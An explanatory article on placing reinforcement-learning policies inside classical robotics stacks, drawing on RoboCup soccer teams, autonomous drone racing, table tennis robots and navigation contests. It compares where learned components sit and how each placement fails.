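# Reinforcement learning inside a classical robotics stack: how hybrid robots are built and how reliable they are in multi-robot play

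## The classical robot stack, reinforcement learning and robot soccer

A mobile robot has to turn sensor measurements into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can produce the software for this in two broad ways. The older way is to build a classical stack, dividing the job into modules for perception, state estimation, behaviour and motion control, and engineering each module separately. The newer way is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, until its actions earn a high score. Training produces a policy, which is a function, here usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to an action. A hybrid robot has at least one such policy among hand-built modules. Much of the evidence about hybrids comes from RoboCup, an annual international robotics competition, where teams with hybrid robots won humanoid soccer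 titles in 2024 and 2026.

### One camera image through the stack

B-Human, a team from the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, publishes its soccer software, and other teams build on it. The 2026 version runs on the K1, a humanoid robot from Booster Robotics. According to *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026), the software has well over 100 components, each solving one subproblem of playing soccer. A single image passes through them as follows.

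The camera delivers 60 images a second, according to B-Human's *Architecture*. A neural network named YOLOX outputs a box around every ball and robot in the image. The K1's camera has a wide field of view, which stretches objects near the border, so further code corrects the ball's position and works out where each robot stands on the ground. Other routines, which the team kept from its previous robot, find the field lines and the points where they cross. The list of detections then moves on to the next stage. (YOLOX learned from labelled pictures, without any reinforcement learning. "Classical" describes how engineers divide the work, and a classical stack may well contain neural networks.)

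State estimation combines these detections with joint and motion readings, messages from teammates and the robot's previous estimate. The result, called the state estimate, is the robot's best guess of where it, the ball and the other robots are. B-Human's estimators are statistical filters that also use a friction model to predict where a rolling ball will stop.

Behaviour comes next. B-Human's *Behavior Architecture Overview* divides it into two layers. The upper layer decides which position each robot takes, which robot plays the ball, and whether that robot should shoot, pass, clear or dribble. The lower layer carries out the task by calling skills, which are reusable movement routines with parameters, such as walking to a point or kicking in a given direction. It outputs three requests, one each for the arms, the head and the movement of the body.

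The motion code turns these requests into target angles for the K1's 22 joints and sends new targets 500 times a second. It therefore sends about eight sets of targets per image, and between images it can use only joint angles, body acceleration and rotation rates. The same design ran more slowly on the NAO, the smaller robot that B-Human used before, where the team processed images from two cameras at 30 Hz each and ran the motion code at 83 Hz.

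Teams can use learning at more than one stage of this chain. For 2026, B-Human switched to reinforcement learning policies for walking, kicking and standing up but kept hand-written tactics above them (B-Human, *Change Log 2026*, 2026). Two years earlier, WisTex United, a joint team of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Texas at Austin, had instead trained policies for the behaviour module and used B-Human's code for perception, localisation and movement (Labiosa, Wang and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, 2024).

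### Reinforcement learning for a single robot

Training runs in a loop. The robot observes something, its policy outputs an action, the world changes, and a rule written by the engineers assigns the result a number called the reward. The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with later ones counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Engineers influence the outcome through the reward and the situations in which the robot practises, without anyone labelling the correct action.

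Labiosa and colleagues formalise the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, O, Ω, γ). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events in the match.

| Symbol | Meaning | Soccer example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | True positions and speeds of the ball and every robot |
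| A | The actions open to the robot | A requested walking speed forwards and sideways, and a turning speed |
| P | Transition function: the probability of each next state, given state and action | A nudged ball rolls straight ahead or glances off the foot |
| R | Reward function: a number for each state and action | A positive number when the ball moves towards the opposing goal |
| O | The possible observations | An estimated ball position, or no ball at all |
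| Ω | Observation model: the probability of each observation | With an opponent in front of the ball, "no ball" becomes likely |
| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as a goal now |

The aim is to find a policy π that maximises J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where t counts time steps from zero and E is the average over everything random in the match.

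O and Ω express partial observability, which means the robot must act without seeing the full state of the world. One observation is rarely enough, since a ball that has just disappeared behind a robot is still on the field. In theory, the policy should therefore receive the whole history of observations or a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. A hybrid usually gives the policy less information. The WisTex United policies, for example, receive the estimated positions of the ball and other relevant objects, plus the last three ball positions as a short memory.

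The same seven symbols also fit a policy that only walks, whose actions are joint targets and whose states include joint angles. What counts as the "world" depends on where the policy is in the stack. For a policy that chooses where to go, the walking code, the motors and the turf all belong to P, while the camera, the detector and the state estimator belong to Ω. An engineer who installs a faster walk therefore changes the problem that this policy learned to solve, even if the policy itself stays the same.

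### Several robots at once

The standard model for soccer's many decision-makers is a stochastic game, or Markov game. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025) defines it for n agents as (S, A₁, …, Aₙ, p, r₁, …, rₙ), where S is the set of states and each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and reward function rᵢ. The transition function p(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of the next state s′ given the current state and every agent's action, so where the ball goes may depend on both the striker's kick and the defender's simultaneous step. In a purely cooperative game, all agents share one reward function, as two teammates do if both receive the same reward for a goal, while opponents have conflicting rewards.

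This definition gives each policy the full state, so it leaves out partial observability. That fits how Labiosa and Hanna train their policies, in a simulator that supplies exact positions. On their physical robots, the same policies have to work from estimates.

A single learner can often ignore the game. Suppose robot 1 learns while robot 2 follows a fixed policy π₂. Averaging over the actions that robot 2 might take gives

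P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over a₂. The left-hand side has the form of an ordinary one-robot transition function. Robot 2 has become part of the environment, on the same footing as the friction of the turf, and this is how Labiosa and colleagues treat other robots in their 2024 system.

The step is valid only while π₂ stays the same. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994), which introduced the framework to the field, notes that the one-agent formulation can only treat other agents as part of the environment, so their behaviour is fixed. A teammate that learns at the same time breaks this assumption, as does an opponent whose programmers upload new code at half-time, which RoboCup's rules permit. Littman's example was a two-player game with directly opposed goals in which the best policy is random, though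 a player facing a fixed environment never needs a random policy.

Most of the systems in robot soccer train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and using that experience several times to make small improvements to the policy. For each action it estimates an advantage Â, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, and it tracks the ratio r between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It then maximises the average of min(r·Â, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â). With ε = 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good action more probable once its probability has risen by 20%, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the policy. On seven simulated robot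 tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, this version scored 0.82. Without any limit on the updates the score was −0.39, largely because one task went far below random. Penalising large changes instead of clipping gave 0.62 to 0.74, which suggests that limiting the updates matters more than the particular formula used to do it. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the de facto standard for robots trained in simulation, mainly because it scales easily to thousands of simulated robots in parallel, although the paper favours newer algorithms that reuse older experience.

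### Why engineers mix the two

The classical stack's advantages are mostly practical. Engineers can test one module without changing the others, and they can change a rule between matches without retraining anything. Teams can also build up good modules over the years. WisTex United began with localisation, perception and movement code that a champion team had already tuned, so it did not have to learn any of these.

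The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate each situation and write code for it, and old compromises stay in the code. In its 2026 application to the competition, B-Human noted that its vision system still contained compromises made for the NAO's slow processor. Each hand-built controller also relies on a simplified model of the robot's body and becomes unreliable where that model is wrong.

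Reinforcement learning needs no such model inside the controller, and it can find movements or tactics that no programmer thought of. But it needs an enormous amount of practice, nearly all of which has to take place in simulation. Differences between the simulator and the world, known as the reality gap, can make behavior that works in simulation fail on the robot. The amount of practice needed also grows steeply with the length and complexity of the task. An end-to-end policy is one network that maps sensor readings or robot state directly to joint commands for the whole task. Other researchers have trained such policies to play short one-against-one matches from camera images, but Labiosa and colleagues judged the approach infeasible for 20-minute matches between whole teams. Even with the walking already solved, training one robot across the full field in their realistic simulator would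 have taken weeks.

Some direct evidence that the two approaches complement each other comes from outside soccer. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) reports tests on Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics. A network first learned to imitate a hand-built controller, then improved through reinforcement learning while a penalty pulled it back towards the controller. The strength of the penalty varied with the robot's state. The resulting policy was more robust than the controller alone and than the learning baselines, which included pure reinforcement learning and a variant that applied the same penalty strength everywhere, even in states where the controller's assumptions fail. This supports the idea that hand-built knowledge and trial and error compensate for different weaknesses. However, the approaches were combined during training to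 produce a single network, so the result doesn't show how well separate learned and hand-written modules work together.

Separate modules also create problems at their interfaces. The policy has to work with the output of the state estimator and the walking code, including errors it may never have encountered in training.

### RoboCup as a test

In 1997, RoboCup's founders set the goal of building autonomous robots that could beat the human World Cup champions by 2050. The yearly matches are already useful for studying hybrids, because a complete system has to run for a long time, in public, against opponents that its builders do not control.

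Until 2025 the main venue for this kind of software contest was the Standard Platform League. Every team used the same robot, Aldebaran's NAO, which has 25 degrees of freedom, two cameras and a four-core processor. RoboCup's 2024 rules for the league forbade hardware changes, human control during play and computing off the robot. A match had two halves of ten minutes on a field of 9 by 6 metres. The robots had to listen for the referee's whistle, because the radio signal that play had begun came 15 seconds later. A team that missed the whistle stood still while its opponents played.

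A team may send only 1,200 messages per match, each of at most 128 bytes, and a team that exceeds the limit finishes the match with zero goals. Over 20 minutes, that is about one message a second for the whole team, or one every seven seconds from each of seven robots. Messages can also arrive late or not at all, so a robot often has to act on outdated information about its teammates.

The league's strongest teams played seven against seven in the Champions Cup, and the others played five against five in the Challenge Shield, a lower division with somewhat simpler rules. WisTex United won the Challenge Shield in 2024, so it won its title against the weaker teams. Labiosa and colleagues reply that every team had access to the code of earlier top performers. The rules do require participants to publish their code after the tournament, and other teams may use it if they cite it and add something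 new of their own. A new behaviour architecture counted as a new contribution, but hand-written soccer behaviours did not.

TU Dortmund (2025), whose students and staff field a team, reported that the league could not continue in this form after the NAO's manufacturer became insolvent. B-Human's *Open Research Challenge* had also called the NAO exhausted as a platform after more than 17 years, especially for research on movement. In July 2025 the RoboCup Federation announced that the league would merge with part of the Humanoid League, in which teams could build their own robots. The plan soon expanded to include the whole Humanoid League. The new Humanoid Soccer League played its first tournament in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July 2026.

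RoboCup's *Humanoid Soccer League* (2026) sorts robots by size into three divisions: Small (under 110 cm and 15 kg), Middle (under 125 cm and 25 kg) and Large (under 190 cm and 80 kg). NAOs may still play in the Small Division. In the Middle Division, teams field three or five robots. B-Human won that division's first title with the Booster K1, which is about twice the size of a NAO and more than three times as heavy. Booster, which also makes the T1, lent teams robots of both types for the tournament. RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) raised the message budget to 12,000 per match, with up to 512 bytes per message. Each robot in a team of five can thus send about two messages a second.

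Opponents change from match to match. RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026) lists five seeding rounds for the Middle Division, which mostly paired teams with similar records, followed by a knockout stage. B-Human played eight official matches in this division against six teams, and could not train against most of them beforehand.

The merger makes it harder to tell how much learning contributes to a team's results. When all teams used identical NAOs, a difference in score had to come from software or luck, but in the new league a team may also win because it has a better robot. Borrowed code makes learning's contribution harder to isolate in both leagues. When WisTex United won a match in 2024, for example, B-Human's perception and walking code contributed to the win.

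## Where a learned component can sit in the stack

An engineer who adds a learned policy to a robot has to decide which module supplies its input and which module uses its output. These choices determine what the policy has to learn, which errors in other modules affect it, and which faults a programmer can still fix by hand. In robot soccer, WisTex United used a learned policy to make decisions that hand-built skills carried out, while B-Human kept its tactics hand-written and used learning for movement. Systems for drone racing, table tennis and ground navigation use other arrangements, mostly on a single robot, which makes failures easier to trace.

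### A learned controller fed by a classical state estimate

In drone racing, human pilots fly drones through a course of gates using video from an onboard camera, at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. Swift, from the University of Zurich and Intel Labs, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. Its learned controller replaces the usual path planning and tracking, and takes its input from a classical state estimator (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

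The estimator tracks the drone's motion from camera images and inertial measurements, finds the corners of the gates with a neural network, and combines both results in a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its uncertainty. The learned policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its own previous action. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional controller converts into motor commands. Training the policy with PPO took 100 million simulated steps, which ran in 50 minutes on one workstation.

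At racing speed, motion blur makes the camera-based tracking drift. Kaufmann and colleagues measured this error and added it to the simulator. They recorded three runs, about 50 seconds of flight, and compared the drone's own estimates with its true position from a motion-capture system of fixed cameras around the course. They fitted Gaussian processes to the differences. These statistical models can generate many plausible error patterns instead of one average. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps on estimates that drifted like the real ones. A simpler model corrected the simulated accelerations using the five most similar moments in the flight data.

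In simulation, the team compared Swift with two other learned policies and with a classical controller that followed a precomputed time-optimal path. With simple physics and a perfect state estimate, all four finished the course, and the classical controller was fastest. When the team made either the physics or the state estimate realistic, Swift still finished and lost little time, but none of the others completed a single lap. Swift had an unfair advantage as the only system with real flight data, so the team gave the others the same model of perception error. They then completed more of the course, but only Swift finished reliably, so the flight data account for only part of its lead.

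Swift won 15 of 25 races against human pilots: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time by half a second. If Swift and its opponents were evenly matched, it would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

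The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) ruled out motion capture. At its April 2025 event, each drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, and teams had to tune using only onboard data. MonoRace, from the MAVLab team at Delft University of Technology, won by beating the other autonomous drones and then three human world champions in a knockout tournament. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps. The organisers' results list 17.18 and 16.59 seconds for its quarter-final and semi-final, but no time for either drone in the final.

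MonoRace's policy takes over more of the stack than Swift's. It is a small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, so no hand-built controller remains below it. The state estimator in front of it is still a separate module, which let the team fix a cause of crashes without retraining the policy. In sharp turns, the accelerometer exceeded its 16 g limit and gave false readings, which corrupted the state estimate. The team changed the estimator to use the prediction of a physical model of the drone in place of the reading whenever the two disagreed strongly. The policy that won the time trial finished two of four flights before the change and all three after it. Three flights are weak evidence, since a drone with a 50% success rate would finish three in a row one time in eight. Stronger evidence comes from the logs of the failed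 flights, on which the new estimator correctly traced the drone's path into the gate.

The characteristic weakness of this placement is that the policy treats wrong state estimates as correct. Bahnam and colleagues say their control network assumes perfect state estimation. Their simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it left out vision errors. Faster policies also left less room for such errors. The most reliable policy took about 23 seconds to fly the course and finished 88.4% of its 43 flights.

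Other racing results are consistent with this pattern, although none isolates the effect of learning. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a planner-based entry in the same time trial. The drone reached 43.2 km/h, less than half of MonoRace's top speed, but the two teams' software differed in many other ways. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that a modular drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture and was competitive with a champion in one without it. Because the opponents differed, the comparison is only weak evidence of how much good tuning data improve performance.

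Minchan Kim won the next A2RL contest between humans and autonomous drones in January 2026, beating TII Racing's drone by five heats to four when it clipped a gate in the deciding heat, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026), which the losing team's institute published. A researcher on the team said that Kim could recover after a fall and their drone could not. She also named unfamiliar lighting and the disturbance from nearby drones as causes of failure. TII recorded the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, and MAVLab won the multi-drone title, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). Racing several drones at once remains unreliable. MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into one in 2025, and in a four-drone race in 2026 only one drone completed the track.

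### A selector above a library of skills

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot, an arm mounted on rails, that used separate modules to choose a stroke and to execute it. The team trained 17 skill policies to execute the strokes, such as one for a forehand aimed to the left and one for a backhand return of an underspin serve. Each policy receives recent ball positions and velocities along with the robot's joint positions, and outputs joint velocities 50 times a second. The team trained them with an evolutionary method, which tries many small variations of a policy and moves towards the better ones, because PPO had produced jerkier movements.

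A partly hand-written selector chooses one skill each time the opponent hits the ball. A small network first chooses between forehand and backhand. In a rally, five hand-written rules then each pick a candidate skill, using tables of how well every skill has returned similar balls. The selector draws one of the candidates at random, weighted toward skills that have a high return rate or have worked well against this opponent.

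The robot keeps the chosen skill until the opponent's next hit. When the team tried switching skills mid-swing, the new skill started with the arm in a position that hadn't come up in its training, and performed poorly. Every skill starts from the same pose so that any skill can follow any other.

The robot played 29 people it had not faced before and won 13 matches. It won every match against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced players. The robot could not serve, so the human always did, and neither side could win a point directly from the serve.

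A selector cannot make up for a skill that is missing from the library. The robot returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none with a lot of it. Players who mentioned underspin when describing their tactics were significantly more likely to have won. Simulated performance also predicted poorly which skill would work. The robot's most-used rally skill, a fast backhand, landed 70% of its returns in simulation but 41% in the matches, where opponents were trying to make it fail. However, engineers can add a skill to the library without changing those they have already tested, whereas any change to a single large network means testing everything again.

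Later table tennis robots include humanoids. *HITTER* (2025) reports that one returned 24 of 26 thrown balls and kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, then tested how much the choice of target alone contributes to performance. Once per stroke, a selector network picks one of nine regions of the table as the target, using the last five ball positions, both players' positions and its own previous target. A hand-built planner calculates how the racket must meet the ball to send it there, and a learned controller moves the robot's 29 joints accordingly. The team trained the controller first, then froze it and trained the selector through self-play against earlier copies of itself.

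In the simulated matches, both sides had the same frozen controller, so only the choice of target differed. The learned selector won 89% of points against a rule that always aimed at the centre, 82% against random targets and 73% against a rule that aimed as far as possible from the opponent. The 73% matters most because hitting away from the opponent is probably the first tactic a programmer would write. On hardware, the robot beat one recreational player in three games, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9, with external systems tracking the ball and the player. Dong and colleagues did not test the simpler rules against that player, so the games don't show how much the selector contributed.

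Sony's Ace has by far the best match record of these robots. It won three of five matches against elite players but lost its first two against professionals, according to Gizmodo. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it beat seven ranked professionals under official rules between February and April 2026. Its policies also went straight from training in simulation to matches. However, *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) attributes much of the achievement to a body designed for professional play. Ace's record is therefore evidence of how far learned control can go on fast enough hardware, but it is little evidence about the value of choosing between skills.

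### A learned correction to a classical controller

Engineers who already have a working controller may prefer to improve it instead of replacing it. In residual reinforcement learning, the robot executes the sum of two outputs:

a = a_classical + a_learned.

The classical controller computes its usual action. The policy receives the robot's state, and often the classical action as well, and outputs a correction. If engineers set the network's last layer to zero before training, the correction starts at zero and the robot initially behaves as it did before. But training adds random variation to explore, so safety early in training depends on how well the controller absorbs small disturbances. Many designs also cap the size of the correction.

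A single joint shows when a correction does harm. Suppose the controller acts like a spring of stiffness k, and an unmodelled load d pushes the joint away from its target. At rest the error is

e = (d + a_learned) / k.

Without a correction, the error is d/k. If the policy has learned a_learned = −d, the error disappears. But if the load existed only in the simulator, the real joint has an error of −d/k, as large as the one the correction was meant to remove. If the real load pushes the other way, the correction doubles the error. A correction helps only when it opposes the real load and is less than twice as large. Capping it at c limits the extra error at rest to c/k, but a capped correction that arrives late can still make a moving robot oscillate. Some controllers also have an integral term, which builds up until a steady error disappears, so they gradually cancel a constant correction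 as they would any other constant disturbance.

Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Designing a Skilled Soccer Team for RoboCup*, list grasping, throwing and walking on unpredictable terrain among the uses of learned corrections. Their team, FC Portugal, used the method in a league for simulated humanoids. They first trained a robot to sprint straight ahead at 3.69 metres per second, then averaged its joint positions over one gait cycle to get a fixed pattern of 14 time steps, lasting 0.28 seconds. They trained corrections to this pattern so that the robot could curve towards the ball. The resulting kick-off move produced 38% of the team's goals at RoboCup 2021. With later skills built on other simple patterns, the team won the league in 2022 and 2023.

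FC Portugal's base patterns leave the network less to learn, and a single hidden layer was enough. They don't provide a safe start, since they need not be useful movements on their own. Abreu and colleagues also advise against base patterns that react to the environment when there are many possible situations, because training may take the robot into situations where the pattern is untested, and its erratic output then disrupts learning. The humanoid controller of Dong and colleagues is a borderline case from outside soccer. Its 29 outputs are offsets from a fixed default pose, so the classical term is a constant, and with zero correction the robot just aims for that pose. In both systems, adding the learned output to a classical term makes learning easier but doesn't provide a competent controller to fall back on.

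Repairs are awkward because the two terms depend on each other. An engineer who retunes the classical controller also changes what the correction is correcting, and has to test the sum again and perhaps retrain. (Swift's "residual models" are something else: they correct the simulator during training and add nothing to the drone's actions in flight.)

### Learned settings for a classical planner

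Instead of adding to a classical module's output, a policy can adjust its settings. Many ground robots have a planner that repeatedly generates candidate movements, discards those that would cause a collision and picks the best of the rest. Its behaviour depends on parameters such as the maximum speed, the number of candidates and the required distance from obstacles. Engineers usually settle on one compromise, although an open hall and a narrow gap call for different values. In adaptive planner parameter learning, a policy changes the values as the robot drives:

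θₜ = π(oₜ), uₜ = Planner(oₜ, θₜ).

Here oₜ is what the robot observes at time t, θₜ is the set of parameters and uₜ is the command to the wheels. The policy can learn from human demonstrations, from human corrections or by reinforcement learning.

Since the policy never commands the wheels directly, the planner still checks every movement for collisions. This protection weakens if the distance from obstacles is one of the learned parameters, because the policy can then reduce it. The planner's limitations also remain, so the robot stays stuck if no combination of parameters yields a path through a gap.

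MonoRace benefited from a simpler version of the idea, in which the team tuned parameters between flights without reinforcement learning. The drone's camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after crashes and repairs. The team therefore searched for the camera angles that best aligned the expected outlines of the gates with those in the recorded images. In one test on real race data, the search started with each of the three angles 2 degrees off, and after 40 steps all were within 1 degree of a conventional calibration. A small amount of data was enough because there were so few parameters to adjust.

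The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) tests complete navigation systems, which may use classical, learned or mixed methods. A wheeled robot has to cross a cluttered course as fast as possible without touching anything. The first edition had five teams in simulation and three in the physical final. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) concluded that the problem is far from solved, even though it looks simple to experienced roboticists. The next year's edition had ten teams and six finalists. The 2023 report of the same title found progress towards systems that work in new courses without adjustment, but many teams still struggled with very dense obstacles and higher speeds. The third edition had six teams and four finalists, and the 2024 report observed that teams had adopted new machine-learning methods while converging on a few common practices.

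These contests are too small to show where in the stack a learned component works best. With three to six finalists a year, one well-tuned system can decide the ranking, and a team's result also depends on its sensing, its top speed and how cautiously it drives. The fact that teams have converged on common practices is more informative, since it suggests that experienced teams are learning from one another which combinations work on a real robot.

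### One network for the whole task

An end-to-end policy removes the interfaces between modules. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) trained one to play one-against-one soccer on small humanoids with 20 joints. The network receives the robot's joint and motion readings and the positions of the ball and the opponent, and outputs joint targets. A motion-capture system supplied those positions, so the robot did not have to perceive the ball or the opponent itself.

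The results show why engineers find the approach attractive. The policy walked 181% faster than the robot's scripted controller, turned 302% faster and took 63% less time to get up. Its kick was no faster than the scripted one from a standing start, but 34% faster with a run-up. However, the scripted controller was a modest baseline because it followed preset trajectories without reacting to sensors. The learned policy walked at 0.57 metres per second on the real robot, compared with 0.20 for the scripted walk. Parameterised controllers of the type that leading RoboCup teams use had reached 0.45 metres per second on a simulated version of the robot.

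Even this policy needed some structure from its designers. When the team trained it on the full game from the start, the robot either rolled along the ground or stood upright without learning to score. So they trained separate policies for getting up and for scoring, then combined them in one network that kept learning through self-play. When tested on standing up and scoring within ten seconds, the robot succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality.

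Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the motion capture. Their policy received 40 by 30 pixel images from a camera on the robot's head and had a memory of earlier images. To make the simulated images realistic, the team built 3D models of the room from 250 to 300 photographs, under several lighting conditions. The robot learned to search for the ball and follow it with its head without a specific reward for doing so, and it walked as fast as a version that received exact positions.

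Scoring transferred much less well. The robot scored in 86% of simulated penalty attempts but only 40% of 20 real ones. The version with exact positions also did worse on the real robot, falling from 82% to 58%, so poor vision cannot explain the whole loss. Tirumala and colleagues also cite lighting and motion blur, which affected the camera-based policy, and slightly uneven ground, which affected the paths of the robot and the ball.

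An end-to-end policy also makes it hard to find out which part of the job went wrong. Tirumala and colleagues trained small networks to read the ball's position from the policy's internal signals, and found that the policy kept track of the ball even when it was out of view. This helps with diagnosis, but it doesn't give engineers a module they can replace, the way the MonoRace team replaced its estimator.

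End-to-end learning, from camera images to motor commands, has since advanced in drone racing. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes an end-to-end policy for the same type of drone that MonoRace flew. Its introduction notes that Swift and MonoRace, the systems that had beaten human champions, were modular, and that no end-to-end vision method had yet combined champion-level flight, full transfer from simulation, and onboard computing. Bahnam and colleagues themselves suggest end-to-end learning as a way to stop the controller from relying on a perfect state estimate.

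### Code that an AI agent writes

Coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs, can now produce the part of a robot's software that people used to write by hand. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. One writes a program that calls the robot's perception and movement functions. The other looks for a weakness in the program and sets up a simulated scene or a related task in which it fails. The first agent then revises its code. The system accepts a revision only if it does better on the new case and no worse on any earlier one. After several rounds the program is final, and the robot runs it without consulting the agent that wrote it.

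Programs that the agents had refined on one task succeeded in 62.8% of attempts at related simulated tasks, compared with 11.7% without the second agent. On a real robot arm, they succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four new tasks, while programs from a single agent failed every time. In these tasks, such as picking up and placing objects, the scene could change during a run, but no opponent was trying to stop the robot.

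This work changes who writes the behaviour module but adds no new placement. The finished program takes the place of hand-written behaviour code, with the same inputs and outputs, and engineers can read and edit it. Trial and error shapes the program, but no network is trained by reinforcement learning, so a robot that runs it is a hybrid only if another module contains a learned policy. This approach could still change the balance between the placements by taking over some of the work of anticipating situations. Other systems call a language model each time the robot performs a task. In those systems, the model is a learned decision-maker inside the stack, and the robot has to wait for its answers.

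### The placements compared

WisTex United's policies belong in the table's row for learned decisions, and B-Human's learned walking, kicking and standing up belong in the row for learned controllers.

| Placement | Data needed | Ease of repair | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller behind a state estimator | Swift: 100 million simulated steps, then about 50 seconds of real flight for fine-tuning | Good for the estimator, which engineers can change alone; new movements need retraining | The policy acts on a wrong state estimate |
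| Learned decisions or selector above skills | DeepMind's table-tennis robot: about 14,000 real rally balls, collected over three months, plus billions of simulated steps for the skills | Good: engineers can add a skill or change a rule separately | No skill fits the situation, or a switch starts a skill in an unfamiliar position |
| Learned correction to a controller | Less than learning the whole movement, if the base controller or pattern is useful | Awkward: a change to the controller can invalidate the correction | The correction opposes an error that the real robot does not have |
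| Learned settings for a planner | Usually little, because there are few values to learn | Good: engineers can inspect the settings or restore fixed ones | The planner has no suitable movement, or the policy reduces a safety margin |
| End-to-end policy | Most: a simulator of the whole task and, for vision, realistic images | Poor: most faults require retraining | Success falls sharply on the real robot, with no module to blame |

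## Learned decisions above hand-built skills

WisTex United's learned policies make decisions that B-Human's movement skills carry out, and no policy controls a joint directly. The team borrowed these skills from the version of B-Human's code that won the 2023 Champions Cup.

In 2023, the Wisconsin half of the later joint team entered a forerunner of this system in the Challenge Shield as the BadgerBots and finished third. Hanna's *BadgerBots 2023 Code Release* describes how its attackers, defenders and goalkeeper used learned behaviour on top of B-Human's 2021 code. *Badger Bots Team Description Paper* (Labiosa, Cong and Hanna, 2026) says that in its first year the team relied on a shielding mechanism to limit overly aggressive play, and tuned it in simulation to avoid damaging collisions between real robots.

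For 2024 the joint team moved to B-Human's 2023 code. It also replaced the learned policies of 2023, which corresponded to roles, with policies for situations, such as a ball close to the opposing goal, so one robot may use several of them in a single attack.

### Four policies and the skills they call

Labiosa and colleagues judged it infeasible to train a single policy for all situations in SimRobot, B-Human's detailed but slow simulator, so they trained four policies with PPO. They trained the near-goal policy in SimRobot and the other three in AbstractSim, their own two-dimensional simulator, which represents robots as rectangles without legs or feet.

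The ball-duel policy outputs forward, sideways and turning speeds relative to the robot's body, and B-Human's walking code carries them out. The robot can therefore adjust its path at every step and push the ball along with its feet. On real robots, the policy handled the ball well when opponents were close, although it had trained without opponents. But it walked slowly when the ball was far away, kicked imprecisely and struggled near the goal. Two of the other policies make up for these weaknesses.

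The mid-field policy deals with the slow walking and imprecise kicks by leaving more of the work to hand-built code. It outputs only an adjustment to the kick direction, which is measured relative to the field so that it doesn't change as the robot turns. The software limits the size of the adjustment to keep the robot stable. B-Human's walk-and-kick skill then plans a path around obstacles, brings the robot to the ball and kicks, so the policy gives up control over individual steps. In its 2026 software, B-Human plans longer routes by treating each obstacle as a circle and searching for a path that runs partly along the circles' edges.

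The near-goal policy also outputs speeds, but it trained in SimRobot, where the robot has legs and feet that can touch the ball. It received a reward for scoring and a penalty for moving the ball too far from the goal. Because goals are rare early in training, the team added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress. The policy learned to bump the ball towards the goal with small sideways movements, which worked better than stopping to kick. On the real robot, it scored more often than a version trained in AbstractSim.

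The positioning policy moves robots that are not playing the ball. Programmers give each of these robots a "strategy position" on the field, and the policy learns only how to get there while keeping the ball in view and avoiding opponents. Besides the three speeds, the policy outputs a fourth value, and the robot stands still when that value passes a threshold.

| Policy | Inputs besides the current ball position and the last three | Output, and the skill that uses it | Rewards in training | Training scene |
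|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball duel | Whether the robot can kick; the teammate closest to the goal; all goalposts; sides of the field | Forward, sideways and turning speed, for the walking skill | Approaching the ball, moving it towards the goal, scoring | AbstractSim: two teammates, no opponents |
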